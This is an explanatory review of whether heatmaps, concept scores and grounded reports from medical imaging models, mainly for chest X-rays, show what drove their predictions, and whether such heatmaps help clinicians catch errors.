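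The displayed map also shows values between 0 and 1, while the model's calculation uses the raw values behind them. The model averages the highest quarter of the grid, which is 49 cells. If the lesion zone covers only 29 cells, the other 20 must come from outside it. Suppose each cell inside the zone has a raw value of 2. If the 20 outside cells have a raw value of −6, the average is −1.27 and the concept's probability is 0.22. If they have a raw value of −3, the average is −0.04 and the probability is 0.49. The display shows these outside cells as 0.002 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so they look cold in both.

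### Prototypes, tokens and written reports

*Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (Huy, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that compares a scan with typical examples, as radiologists often do with an atlas. It uses image-level concept labels to learn 100 prototypes per concept, each linked to a highlighted area in a training image. It then measures how similar each prototype is to every patch of a new image and calculates the diagnosis from each prototype's highest score. The doctor can view a similarity map for each concept beside the training image that the matching patch resembles.

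On X-rays with tuberculosis, the hottest point of the map lay inside the marked area 60.9% of the time, compared with 55.1% for a plain concept bottleneck model and 8.8% for ProtoPNet, which learns prototypes for diagnoses instead of concepts. After a doctor looked through the 1,400 prototypes and removed 14 that showed something irrelevant, the hit rate rose to 79.5%, while the F1 score for the diagnosis fell from 94.4% to 94.0%.

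Removing 1% of the prototypes had a surprisingly large effect. The researchers scored only the map of the prototype that contributed most to the diagnosis, so a few bad prototypes must have been the top contributors in many images. Huy and colleagues suspect that the slightly higher F1 score before the removal came from shortcuts. Doctors can also reject a concept or mark areas to ignore while they use the system, but in a small test this raised the F1 score by less than one percentage point.

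*ViConEx-Med* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2025) uses a transformer with a separate token for each concept. Each token is a list of numbers that collects information from the patches, and its attention weights show how much of it came from each patch. An extra training term keeps the tokens different from one another. The model predicts concepts such as the colours in a mole or bleeding in the retina, but not a diagnosis, and it needs no outlines for training.

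Averaged over six collections, the full version had a hit rate of 0.534, compared with 0.321 for the best competing method, counting only concepts that the model had predicted correctly. Its Dice score was between 0.65 and 0.79 on five collections of skin images, one of them synthetic, but only 0.40 on retinal images, where many of the lesions are tiny. Removing the hottest areas lowered its accuracy more than the competitor's, which is some evidence that its maps are faithful. However, the final map only partly reflects the attention weights used in the model's calculation, because the researchers multiply those weights by a second map and then spread the result among patches that attend to each other.

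*RadPRISM* (Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split radiologists' reports from 203,602 chest X-ray examinations into passages on 19 concepts, including the heart, pleural effusion and pacemakers. Each concept has a token that collects information from the image. Training moves the token's output closer to the passage on that concept in the patient's own report and away from passages on the same concept in other reports. No one marked locations on the images. With the same image and text encoders, this method had an average AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.717 for training on whole reports.

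The hit rates on CheXlocalize differ greatly between findings. The Grad-CAM and MedicalPatchNet figures come from Wienholt and colleagues, and the two studies selected their cases slightly differently:

| Finding | Grad-CAM | MedicalPatchNet | RadPRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.376 | 0.269 | 0.983 |
| Atelectasis | 0.406 | 0.389 | 0.746 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.392 | 0.320 | 0.657 |
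| Lung lesion | 0.216 | 0.564 | 0.643 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.308 | 0.372 | 0.600 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.195 | 0.794 | 0.100 |

For an enlarged heart, RadPRISM matched the radiologists' hit rate of 0.972, but even Qiu's fixed box matched the heart in every patient by a lenient measure. The results for atelectasis and effusion are therefore better evidence that RadPRISM's maps respond to the individual patient.

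The result for pneumothorax is the opposite. RadPRISM recognised it with an AUROC of 0.973, but the hottest point on its map was in the right place only 10% of the time. Drexel and colleagues suspect that the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung is too fine for the image resolution, and that the model relied on chest tubes or on differences between the two lungs. If so, the map may accurately show the shortcut the model used.

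Part of the problem with enlarged cardiomediastinum is that RadPRISM's list has separate entries for the heart and the rest of the mediastinum, while the CheXlocalize outlines combine them.

### Training on hidden regions

None of these models learns from what happens when someone hides the relevant part of the image. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, add this to the training of a concept bottleneck model. Each concept has a map, and the average of the map is the concept's score, so every cell contributes in proportion to its value. Two training terms match each concept to the marked region and keep its positive values there. A further term compares two edited versions of the same image. One hides the marked region, and the other hides a control region of similar size. The main part of this term is

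log(1 + exp(0.25 − d))

where d is how much further the score falls when the marked region is hidden. Suppose the concept is a bird's red beak. If hiding the beak lowers the score by 1.0 and hiding part of the wing lowers it by 0.1, d is 0.9 and the term is 0.42. If both lower it by 0.5, d is zero and the term is 0.83.

Yan and colleagues tested the model on photographs of everyday objects, animals, buildings, birds, faces, flowers and food, and on computer-generated birds, but not on medical images. In the six collections with marked regions, the maps hit the correct region for 83% to nearly 100% of the concepts, 9 to 42 percentage points more than the best competing method. The measure is lenient because it counts a hit if a 90-by-90-pixel window around the hottest point touches the region. That window covers 16% of a 224-by-224-pixel image.

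The most useful result is that two models can have almost equally good maps but depend on the marked regions to very different degrees. Leaving out the term for hidden regions changed these localisation scores by no more than 1.1 percentage points, but it had a much larger effect on the model's response. With the term, hiding the marked region lowered the concept score by 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations on average, depending on the collection. Without the term, the drop was 0.10 to 0.84. Hiding control regions lowered the score by at most 0.21 in either case. The researchers hid the regions differently from how they were hidden in training, so the model had not simply learned to recognise one kind of edit.

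A medical version would be easiest to build for compact findings such as nodules, where another patch of lung can serve as the control.

### Labels, missing concepts and leakage

Concept labels take a lot of work because experts have to check every concept on every image. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) avoids this by searching the reports of 40,083 chest X-rays for phrases that a radiologist had linked to 11 concepts. The model diagnosed six conditions with an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.683 for an ordinary network. But the labels for the diagnoses came from the same reports, and some of the concepts aren't really signs visible on an X-ray. One of them is "infection", which the radiologist linked strongly to pneumonia, so using it to explain a diagnosis of pneumonia is nearly circular.

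Reports also omit a lot. In the RadPRISM data, more than 90% of the training examinations had no usable text on emphysema or on fibrosis, and both were among the concepts the model recognised least well. Outlines take even more work to produce, but a model may not need many. Yan and colleagues provided concept labels and marked regions for only 5% of the training images, and their maps were still on target more often than those of any competing method.

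A list of concepts can also be incomplete. Rafferty and colleagues allow for diseases missing from their list by giving each finding a small probability of appearing without any listed disease. If pneumonia causes opacities with a probability of 0.6 and unlisted causes do so with a probability of 0.05, a patient with pneumonia has opacities with a probability of 1 − 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.62. This doesn't help if the missing item is a concept. A bottleneck model without an entry for a useful sign must either leave out the sign or encode it in another concept's score.

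Researchers call the latter leakage. Suppose two tumours both have irregular margins, but the network gives the larger one a score of 0.9 and the smaller one 0.7. A doctor reads both scores as meaning that the margin is irregular, while the classifier can use the difference as a measure of size. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of leakage, which is about other concepts, from leakage about the diagnosis itself. Alshami and colleagues measure leakage about the diagnosis by taking the share of uncertainty about the diagnosis that a concept's score removes and subtracting the share that its true label removes. If the score removes 45% and the label 30%, the leakage is 0.15. They found that graded scores leak more than yes-or-no values, but that models restricted to yes-or-no values are harder to train and often less accurate.

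Leakage can occur even when the maps are good. In the breast ultrasound model, a larger lesion fills more of the 49 cells that the model averages. If the raw values are 2 inside the lesion and −3 outside, the probability of "irregular margin" is 0.49 for a lesion of 29 cells and 0.88 for a lesion of 49 cells, although the margin may be the same and all the heat would lie on the lesion in both cases.

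*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a simple check, which is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so if the retrained model still classifies better than chance, it must be using image information other than the named concepts. Tonmoy and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their model's concept scores measure the concepts they are named after.

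## Do the heatmaps of vision-language models tie words to places?

A vision-language model can write that an X-ray shows a small effusion at the base of the left lung. That sentence names the structure, the finding and the finding's size, none of which a classifier's heatmap specifies. A developer may also be able to trace the word "effusion" to particular patches of the X-ray, but the model has linked the word to that place only if those patches caused it to write the word.

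### From a word to a patch

The image part of the model divides the X-ray into patches and converts each one into a token. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, uses 256 tokens in a 16-by-16 grid. The language part writes the answer one piece at a time. At each step it takes information from all the earlier tokens, including the words of the question and of the answer so far. Attention weights determine how much it takes from each token.

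To map the word "effusion", the developer collects the weights from the step that produced it, averages them over the model's layers and attention heads (parallel sets of weights), and keeps only those for the image. If an image has four patches with average weights of 0.06, 0.04, 0.25 and 0.05, they add up to 0.40, and the other 0.60 went to text. Software usually rescales the map, so the third patch appears bright red and the viewer cannot tell that the text had more weight than the whole image.

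A developer can also compute gradients as Grad-CAM does, but from the score of a single word instead of a class score. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes this method for a radiology model from the company Harrison.ai, where "left" and "effusion" in the same sentence each get a map.

Attention maps can miss the evidence because information reaches a word by several routes. The model may detect the signs of an effusion while it processes the question, store them in one of the question's tokens, and attend to that token when it writes "effusion". The map for the word would then show little attention at the effusion. The model can also produce a word from the text alone. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that compared reports written from real and from blank images. The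 more of the preceding report the model received, the less difference the image made.

On microscope images of tissue, the maps barely depend on the word. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, traced attention from the names of tissue features and calculated how many patches it effectively covered:

N = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of attention on patch i. In every model they examined, N was more than 90% of the number of patches, which is close to an even map. This leaves some room for a pattern. With four patches and shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, N is 3.6, also 90%, yet the first patch has four times the attention of the last. The more serious result is that most models' maps stayed much the same when the researchers replaced the named feature with one from another image.

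After training on pathology, Patho-R1's attention overlapped less with the marked regions than that of Qwen2.5-VL, the general model it came from. Patho-R1 answered 11.5 percentage points more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-VL, but its lead was larger without the images, at 17.3 points.

### Hiding one patch at a time

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, July 2026) tested whether attention falls on the image patches that matter to the answer. The audit covered the original MedGemma, two versions of it fine-tuned to answer reworded questions consistently, the chest X-ray model LLaVA-RAD, and the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL. The models answered yes-or-no questions about single findings. The maps show attention from the last text token, so they describe the answer as a whole and not a particular clinical word.

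For each X-ray, the researchers covered the patches with grey one at a time and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. If "yes" leads "no" by 2.0 points, and by 1.5 with a patch hidden, that patch has a causal importance of 0.5. They then compared the patches' order by importance with their order by attention. They also measured how much of each map lay inside the radiologist's box. The results on PadChest were:

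| Model | Rank correlation | Attention in the box | Causal importance in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 0.087 | 0.148 |
| MedGemma, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 0.085 | 0.147 |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 0.091 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.066 | 0.005 |

In MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, attention had a slight negative correlation with causal importance. LLaVA-RAD's correlation was positive but means little, because the model gave the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases. Qwen3-VL had the most attention inside the boxes and would have been rated best on heatmaps alone, yet hiding patches there had little effect. MedGemma's answers, by contrast, depended on the marked area more than its attention maps suggest.

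The negative correlations are weak, and their sign changes between datasets. On 300 questions from VinDr-CXR, another collection with radiologists' boxes, the three MedGemma versions had positive correlations of 0.053 to 0.061. The attention maps therefore give almost no information about which patches matter, and the negative correlations don't show that the cold areas are the important ones.

Other ways of making the map did no better. Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared maps from several methods with the absolute size of each change in the model's preference. For the original MedGemma, the correlation was −0.263 for raw attention, −0.276 for Integrated Gradients and 0.010 for RISE. Attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever they contain, cannot fully explain these results, because Integrated Gradients does not use attention weights.

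The localisation results are mixed. On PadChest, the hottest tenth of MedGemma's attention map covered the radiologists' boxes slightly less well (0.037) than boxes shifted or placed at random (0.042 to 0.052). On CheXlocalize, no method put more than 22% of a vision-language model's relevance inside the radiologists' masks. Grad-CAM maps from two chest X-ray classifiers passed the same checks on CheXlocalize, clearly beating shuffled versions of the maps. However, one of these classifiers had only 20.9% of its relevance inside the masks and a hit rate of 37.5%, compared with 21.4% and 42.9% for the fully fine-tuned MedGemma with raw attention. A share below 22% therefore does not distinguish vision-language models from classifiers.

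The correlation between attention and causal importance matters more, but Sadanandan and Behzadan do not report it for the two classifiers. Qiu's occlusion test, which used a grid of the same size, is a rough substitute. It gave correlations of about 0.2 for class activation mapping and Grad-CAM on a chest X-ray classifier, which are also weak but positive.

Patch size also limits the test. On an X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each of MedGemma's patches spans about 2.2 centimetres, and each of Qwen3-VL's 64 patches spans 4.4. Sadanandan and Behzadan note that such patches may only partly capture smaller findings. With a large effusion, hiding one patch leaves the rest visible, so the answer may barely change. The grey fill could also have distorted the results, much as black patches spoiled the deletion test on breast MRI. The researchers tried other fills, but none produced a positive correlation.

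### Cases where the marked region matters

A heatmap that misses the radiologist's box may be correct if the model relied on something else. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) remove this ambiguity by selecting test cases in which the model relies on the boxed region. For their benchmark, MedGround-Bench, they ask six models whether an X-ray shows a certain finding. They keep a question for a given model only if the model answers correctly, changes its answer when an image editor removes the finding from the boxed region, and does not change it when the editor alters the rest of the image.

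Only 1% to 20% of the questions passed all the checks, depending on the model and the collection. This left 1,880 cases with direct answers and 2,060 in which the model reasoned step by step. Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the questions from one collection correctly, but only 3% passed all the checks. This may be partly because the questions ask about findings that are present, so a model that tends to answer "yes" will usually be right. The editor may also fail to remove every trace of a finding.

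Xiong and colleagues then turned each heatmap into boxes and compared them with the marked regions. For direct answers, the average overlap (IoU) was:

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Best single attention head | 15.9% | 6.9% | 14.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
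| Occlusion | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

Of the 11 existing methods tested, gradient-weighted attention did best on two collections and occlusion on the third. But the boxes from gradient-weighted attention contained practically 100% of every marked region because they also covered much of the surrounding image. A method that highlighted the whole image would produce the same pattern. The average overlap for gradient-weighted attention was about 26% across all cases. Tuning the cut-offs for three other methods, including occlusion, brought their overlap to 25% to 26%, which gave them no clear advantage over a method that marks almost everything.

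MedFocus is the team's own method, and it works with named anatomy. Software outlines 11 structures, such as the left lung and the heart, and blacks out a box around each in turn. The importance of a structure is

Δ = Σ max(0, log p − log p′)

where p is the probability of a word in the model's original answer, p′ is its probability with the structure hidden, and the sum runs over all the words. Suppose the answer is "yes" with a probability of 0.8. If hiding the heart lowers it to 0.2, Δ is log 4 = 1.39. If hiding the left lung lowers it to 0.6, Δ is 0.29, so MedFocus names the heart.

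In longer answers, the drop in each word's probability when the software hides a structure shows which words depend on that structure. In one example, the early words depended on the lungs and the later, more specific ones on the heart. This links words to regions by measuring how the model responds to a change in the image. The method can miss a link because the model still receives its own earlier words, and a word that follows from them keeps its probability whichever structure is hidden.

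The benchmark suits MedFocus well because both change a region and record the response, and because the 11 structures come from ImaGenome, the collection on which MedFocus scored highest. The regions are also coarse. MedFocus chose a lung in most cases, and on VinDr-CXR only 16% of the area it marked lay inside the radiologists' boxes. Still, hiding the structure it chose lowered the average probability of the answer to 0.22, compared with 0.57 for hiding an equally large area elsewhere. Some of that gap arises because MedFocus picks the structure with the largest effect.

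### Harrison.Rad's concepts and heatmaps

A model can name a finding in its answer without having a usable internal representation of it. Mall and colleagues looked for such representations in Harrison.Rad 1.5 by subtracting the average activations for images without a finding from the average for images with it. This gives a direction similar to a concept activation vector. For 17 chest findings, these directions distinguished new X-rays with the finding from those without it, with an average AUROC of 0.873.

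To test whether the model uses the directions, the team added them to the activations, or subtracted them, on X-rays without the finding. They then recorded the change in the score of the finding's name:

| Finding | Subtracted | Added | Added at double strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | −2.18 | +5.86 | +7.61 |
| Enlarged heart | −4.32 | +1.36 | +1.39 |
| Pneumonia | −3.82 | +1.09 | −0.57 |
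| Pleural effusion | −2.01 | −3.20 | −4.95 |
| Atelectasis | −4.44 | −7.44 | −7.63 |

Eight of the 17 findings behaved like the pacemaker: subtracting the direction lowered the score, and both additions raised it. For these, the test is good evidence that the direction affects what the model writes. Mall and colleagues consider the other nine directions dependable for detecting and suppressing a finding. A simpler explanation for cases like effusion and atelectasis is that any large disturbance lowers the word's score. Even at single strength, the added vector was as long as an average activation, and they do not report the effect of adding a random vector of that length.

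The directions contain no location, so location has to come from the heatmaps. On MS-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with boxes drawn by radiologists, the hot region fell on the right area in 90.2% of cases, although only 61.2% of the answers were correct. For fractures in the FracAtlas collection, the hot region fell on the right area in 78.7% of cases, and 90.2% of the answers were correct. The paper does not specify which of its five heatmap methods produced these figures, or whether the maps were for single words or whole answers.

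Mall and colleagues take the MS-CXR result as evidence of genuine visual grounding, since the model attends to the right place even when its answer is wrong. For a doctor, this is a drawback. If 38.8% of the answers were wrong and 9.8% of the maps missed, then at least 29% of all cases, or about three quarters of the wrong answers, combined a wrong answer with a well-placed map.

The hit rate of 90.2% also lacks a control. Seibold, Jaus and colleagues (2026), in *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction*, placed each finding on MS-CXR images at its usual location, regardless of the patient, and had a hit rate of 93.6%. They used a different set of images and counted a hit whenever the region contained the centre of the radiologist's box, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But a hit rate of 90.2% does not prove that a map responds to the individual X-ray. The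 fracture result is more persuasive, because fractures occur in many places.

### Reports with a box for each sentence

Instead of extracting a map from a finished model, developers can train the model to output a location with every finding. *MAIRA-2*, a model from 2024, writes such grounded reports, and *CURE* (2026) gives an example of the format. A sentence about a slight collapse at the base of the right lung ends with the numbers 0.29, 0.66, 0.18 and 0.20. They describe a box centred 29% of the way across the image and 66% of the way down, with 18% of the image's width and 20% of its height. (The patient's right side appears on the left of the X-ray.)

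RadPRISM learned its maps from reports alone, but training a model to write boxes usually requires examples with boxes. *PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) provides 4,555 chest X-rays with 7,037 sentences that each describe a finding. A language model split the original Spanish reports into single findings, then two radiologists from a group of 14 reviewed each finding and drew boxes where possible. About 12% of the findings have no box, often because they are diffuse. Where two sets of boxes exist, their median overlap is only 0.53, so we shouldn't expect even a very good model to match one radiologist's boxes exactly.

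The newest comparison comes from Seibold and colleagues, whose system CheXTR predicts a list of findings, each with a name and one or more of 187 anatomical regions. A template or a small language model then writes the report from the list. The table shows how many of the radiologists' boxed findings each system mentioned, and how often the region for a mentioned finding contained the centre of the box:

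| System | MS-CXR, mentioned | MS-CXR, hits | VinDr-CXR, mentioned | VinDr-CXR, hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual location | given | 0.936 | given | 0.650 |
| MAIRA-2 | 0.713 | 0.910 | 0.312 | 0.865 |
| CheXagent-2 | 0.670 | 0.762 | 0.282 | 0.795 |
| CheXOne | 0.660 | 0.944 | 0.315 | 0.793 |
| CheXTR | 0.798 | 1.000 | 0.387 | 0.963 |

VinDr-CXR is the better test because the control, which guesses the usual location of each finding, is right only 65% of the time there. All four systems did better than that, although they were scored only on the findings they mentioned, while the control had to place every one. CheXTR leads partly because its regions are large and easily contain the centre of a box. Its overlap with the boxes was much lower. For the findings each system mentioned, CheXTR scores about 0.33 on an overlap measure, compared with 0.44 for CheXagent-2.

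These results are far better than those of the attention maps, but they don't show which part of the image led the model to its words. A model that writes a sentence before predicting its box might write "left pleural effusion" because of a chest tube, then place the box at the base of the left lung because effusions collect there. The box would count as correct, and the doctor would have no sign that the model had relied on the tube.

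CheXOne shows that a model can write a sentence and locate its finding in separate steps. It writes reports without boxes, so Seibold and colleagues gave it each finished sentence and had it find the place in the image. On MS-CXR, these boxes hit the right place slightly more often than those MAIRA-2 wrote along with its sentences, but on VinDr-CXR they did so less often. *EviGround-CT* (2026) likewise attaches three-dimensional masks to the sentences of CT reports so that readers can check them. Checking can reveal a sentence that nothing in the scan supports, but the mask does not show why the model wrote it. Such sentences are a known risk in *MIRROR* (2026), a pipeline that turns a classifier's heatmap into a written report.

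Some newer systems select anatomical regions before they generate text. RadCarve, a model by Yang and colleagues, selects sets of regions and then writes a separate passage from the features of each set, without access to the other passages. When the researchers matched its passages to those in real reports, the associated regions agreed with an F1 score of 0.451, compared with 0.185 for RGRG, an older system that describes one region at a time. The passages still do not depend only on the selected regions, because RadCarve also uses a summary that draws on the whole image to write them.

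*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIVE, a model that inspects one region after another and notes an interpretation before it writes the report. Its notes and reports agreed more closely than those of a version that reasoned only in text (0.894 against 0.728, where 1 is perfect). These scores come from before the final stage of training, which rewarded accurate regions and findings. However, a language model had constructed the training examples from finished reports, so ARIVE learned to write plausible reasoning for a report, which may not match how it computes the report.

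A developer can test whether a box shows what produced a sentence by hiding the boxed area and checking whether the sentence becomes less likely than after hiding an equally large area elsewhere. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this for CheXagent-2's yes-or-no answers, using the radiologists' boxes. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the box reduced the model's preference for its answer by 0.568 more than hiding a random area did. On PadChest, the difference was only 0.038, with an error range that includes zero. The model detectably depended on the marked area in only one of the two collections, so a hospital would need to run this test on its own X-rays.

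## Do heatmaps tied to anatomy help clinicians catch errors?

Developers often present heatmaps as a safeguard. If a classifier reports pneumonia but the heat lies on a collarbone, the doctor should notice and disregard the result. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A program could also check every image by measuring how much of the heat lies on the right structure. Both checks work only if wrong predictions tend to have less plausible heatmaps than correct ones. A doctor must also notice the difference and act on it.

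### Checking every prediction by computer

In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues published a large test of the automatic check. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States and tested them on 25,554 other X-rays: 21,834 from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network classified up to 12 findings per X-ray as present or absent, which gave 303,768 decisions per network.

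A flag is a network's decision that a finding is present. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so a good warning signal would have had many errors to catch. The researchers tested anatomical enrichment as the signal, with the whole chest as the region, and compared it with two measures of the network's confidence. One was the margin, the distance between the prediction and the network's threshold for reporting the finding. The other was how closely the predictions for an X-ray and its mirror image agreed.

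The table shows the AUROC for separating correct flags from wrong ones using Grad-CAM enrichment alone, and how much the AUROC changed when the researchers added enrichment to the two confidence measures:

| Site | DenseNet, enrichment alone | Transformer, enrichment alone | DenseNet, change when added | Transformer, change when added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center | 0.484 | 0.524 | +0.002 | +0.000 |
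| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.536 | −0.009 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.522 | −0.023 | +0.002 |

The margin alone scored between 0.61 and 0.69, which is modest but better than enrichment for both networks at every site. The error ranges rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment to the margin in any of these cases.

Enrichment alone was clearly informative only in Hanoi, and even there the margin was more useful. Of the DenseNet's 1,160 flags in Hanoi, 56.6% were wrong, compared with 50.3% of the half with the highest enrichment and 42.1% of the half with the largest margins. But keeping only the half with the largest margins would discard about 168 of the 504 correct flags, so the margin is better suited to deciding which flags a radiologist should double-check than to deleting flags.

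Adding enrichment made the DenseNet's error detector worse in Hanoi because the relation between enrichment and correctness had reversed. The researchers had fitted the detector to labelled X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, where, among flags with similar confidence, those with more relevance on the chest were slightly more often wrong. The detector therefore multiplied the estimated odds that a flag was correct by e^(−0.071) = 0.93 for each standard deviation of enrichment above average. When the researchers refitted it to the Hanoi data, the factor was e^(0.348) = 1.42. Even the refitted detector had no clear advantage over confidence alone (a gain of 0.009, with an error range that includes zero).

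Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings. Suppose heatmaps for an enlarged heart always have an enrichment of 2 and those for pneumonia 1.5, whether the flag is right or wrong. Enrichment then can't show whether any particular heart or pneumonia flag is right. But high enrichment will go with errors at a hospital where most heart flags are wrong and most pneumonia flags are right, and with correct flags at a hospital where the opposite holds. The data fit this explanation, since the median AUROC of the DenseNet's enrichment within single findings was close to chance, at 0.51 at the NIH Clinical Center and 0.53 in Hanoi. Labels may also have contributed, because those from the NIH Clinical Center came from written reports, and some of the "wrong" flags there were probably right.

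Enrichment was more useful for findings the networks had missed, but only after the researchers refitted the detector with labels from the new hospital. The largest gain was 0.052, for the transformer at Stanford. Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital would do better to use these labels to adjust the thresholds. With its original thresholds, the DenseNet detected 42.4% of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH Clinical Center but only 0.8% at Stanford, although its AUROC for oedema at Stanford was 0.83.

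Because the study treated the chest as a single region, a heatmap that highlighted the right lung for a left-sided effusion would have passed the check. A program that compared each finding with its own organ might do better, but it would depend more on accurate masks.

A model's confidence can already help divide work between the model and its users. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) tested this on chest X-rays of patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a sudden and severe lung failure. Letting the model read each X-ray first and pass the uncertain ones to clinicians worked best, and was more accurate than either the model or the clinicians alone.

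### Why a heatmap is not a second opinion

For networks like the DenseNet, a short calculation shows how closely the heatmap and the class score are related. The network's last feature maps lie on a grid of N cells, 100 in this study. The network averages each feature map, multiplies the averages by fixed weights and adds a constant:

z = b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/N) Σᵤ Aᵏᵤ

Here z is the class score, b the constant, wₖ the weight of the k-th feature map and Aᵏᵤ that map's value in cell u. Class activation mapping uses the same weights but skips the averaging, so each cell keeps its own value:

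Mᵤ = Σₖ wₖ Aᵏᵤ

Adding up the whole heatmap gives

Σᵤ Mᵤ = Σₖ wₖ Σᵤ Aᵏᵤ = N · (z − b)

The values in the heatmap add up to N(z − b), where N is the number of cells, z is the class score and b is the constant in that score. Grad-CAM gives almost the same map. The derivative of z with respect to any cell of the k-th feature map is wₖ/N, so Grad-CAM weights that feature map by wₖ/N. Its heatmap is therefore the class activation map divided by N, with negative values set to zero.

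Suppose the grid has four cells, b is −1 and the class activation map is [6, 2; 2, −2]. The values add up to 8, so the score z is 8/4 − 1 = 1. The map [0, 0; 4, 4] also adds up to 8 and gives the same score. If the chest fills the left column, enrichment (counting only positive values) is 1.6 for the first map and 1 for the second. Enrichment therefore adds information about where the evidence lies, which the score doesn't capture.

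The heatmap and the score come from the same feature maps and weights, so a mistake in the feature maps affects both. If the network mistakes a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung, it will produce a high score and a hot area over the lung, just as it would for a real pneumothorax. A doctor who treats the heatmap's plausible location as confirmation of the score is counting the same evidence twice.

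Among flags, enrichment and the margin were almost unrelated, with correlations of at most 0.15, so enrichment was not duplicating the network's confidence. It failed because wrong flags, like correct ones, usually rested on evidence inside the chest. The calculation does not apply to the transformer, which has no averaging step, but the transformer's enrichment was no more useful when the researchers computed it with LIME or SHAP.

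### Clinicians and a biased model

A clinician might still notice things that a single number doesn't show. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, published in 2023. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time.

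They then read six cases with AI predictions, three of them from deliberately biased models. One of these models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older. A randomly chosen half of the participants also saw heatmaps. Compared with the 73% baseline, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
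| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models. The error range runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so heatmaps may help somewhat, but even the largest gain in that range would leave about 4 points unrecovered.

These heatmaps highlighted features outside the lungs that reveal a patient's age, such as bone density, according to the University of Michigan. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, that the team had expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly, but "this was surprisingly not the case". Most of the lost accuracy came from diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have.

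The participants were not radiologists, who might understand such heatmaps better, and a web survey differs from work on a ward. Jabbour also points out that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it is meant to convey. A clinician who does not know that heat on the bones is a warning sign may assume the model has found something they missed.

### More agreement, right or wrong

The best evidence for heatmaps comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They asked 113 radiologists in the United States to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. All the radiologists received a score from an AI model, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. Average balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the score and heatmap. Both groups spent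 about 10 seconds on each X-ray.

Both groups detected 90.4% of lesions, so the heatmaps did not help clinicians find more of them. The whole gain in balanced accuracy came from X-rays without lesions. Balanced accuracy averages the detection rate and the share of lesion-free X-rays judged correctly, so that share rose from about 68% to 77%.

The heatmaps also did not help radiologists catch the model's mistakes. With heatmaps, radiologists followed 82.1% of the model's correct predictions, compared with 72.4% without, but they overruled only 50.8% of its wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% without. The model's published accuracy implies that it was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays and wrong on only 5, so the decline in overruling could be due to chance. On those counts, the average radiologist with heatmaps gained about 4.4 correct answers where the model was right and lost about 0.3 where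 it was wrong. Heatmaps that simply make people agree with a model more often will raise accuracy as long as the model is usually right, but they could lower it at a new hospital where the model is often wrong.

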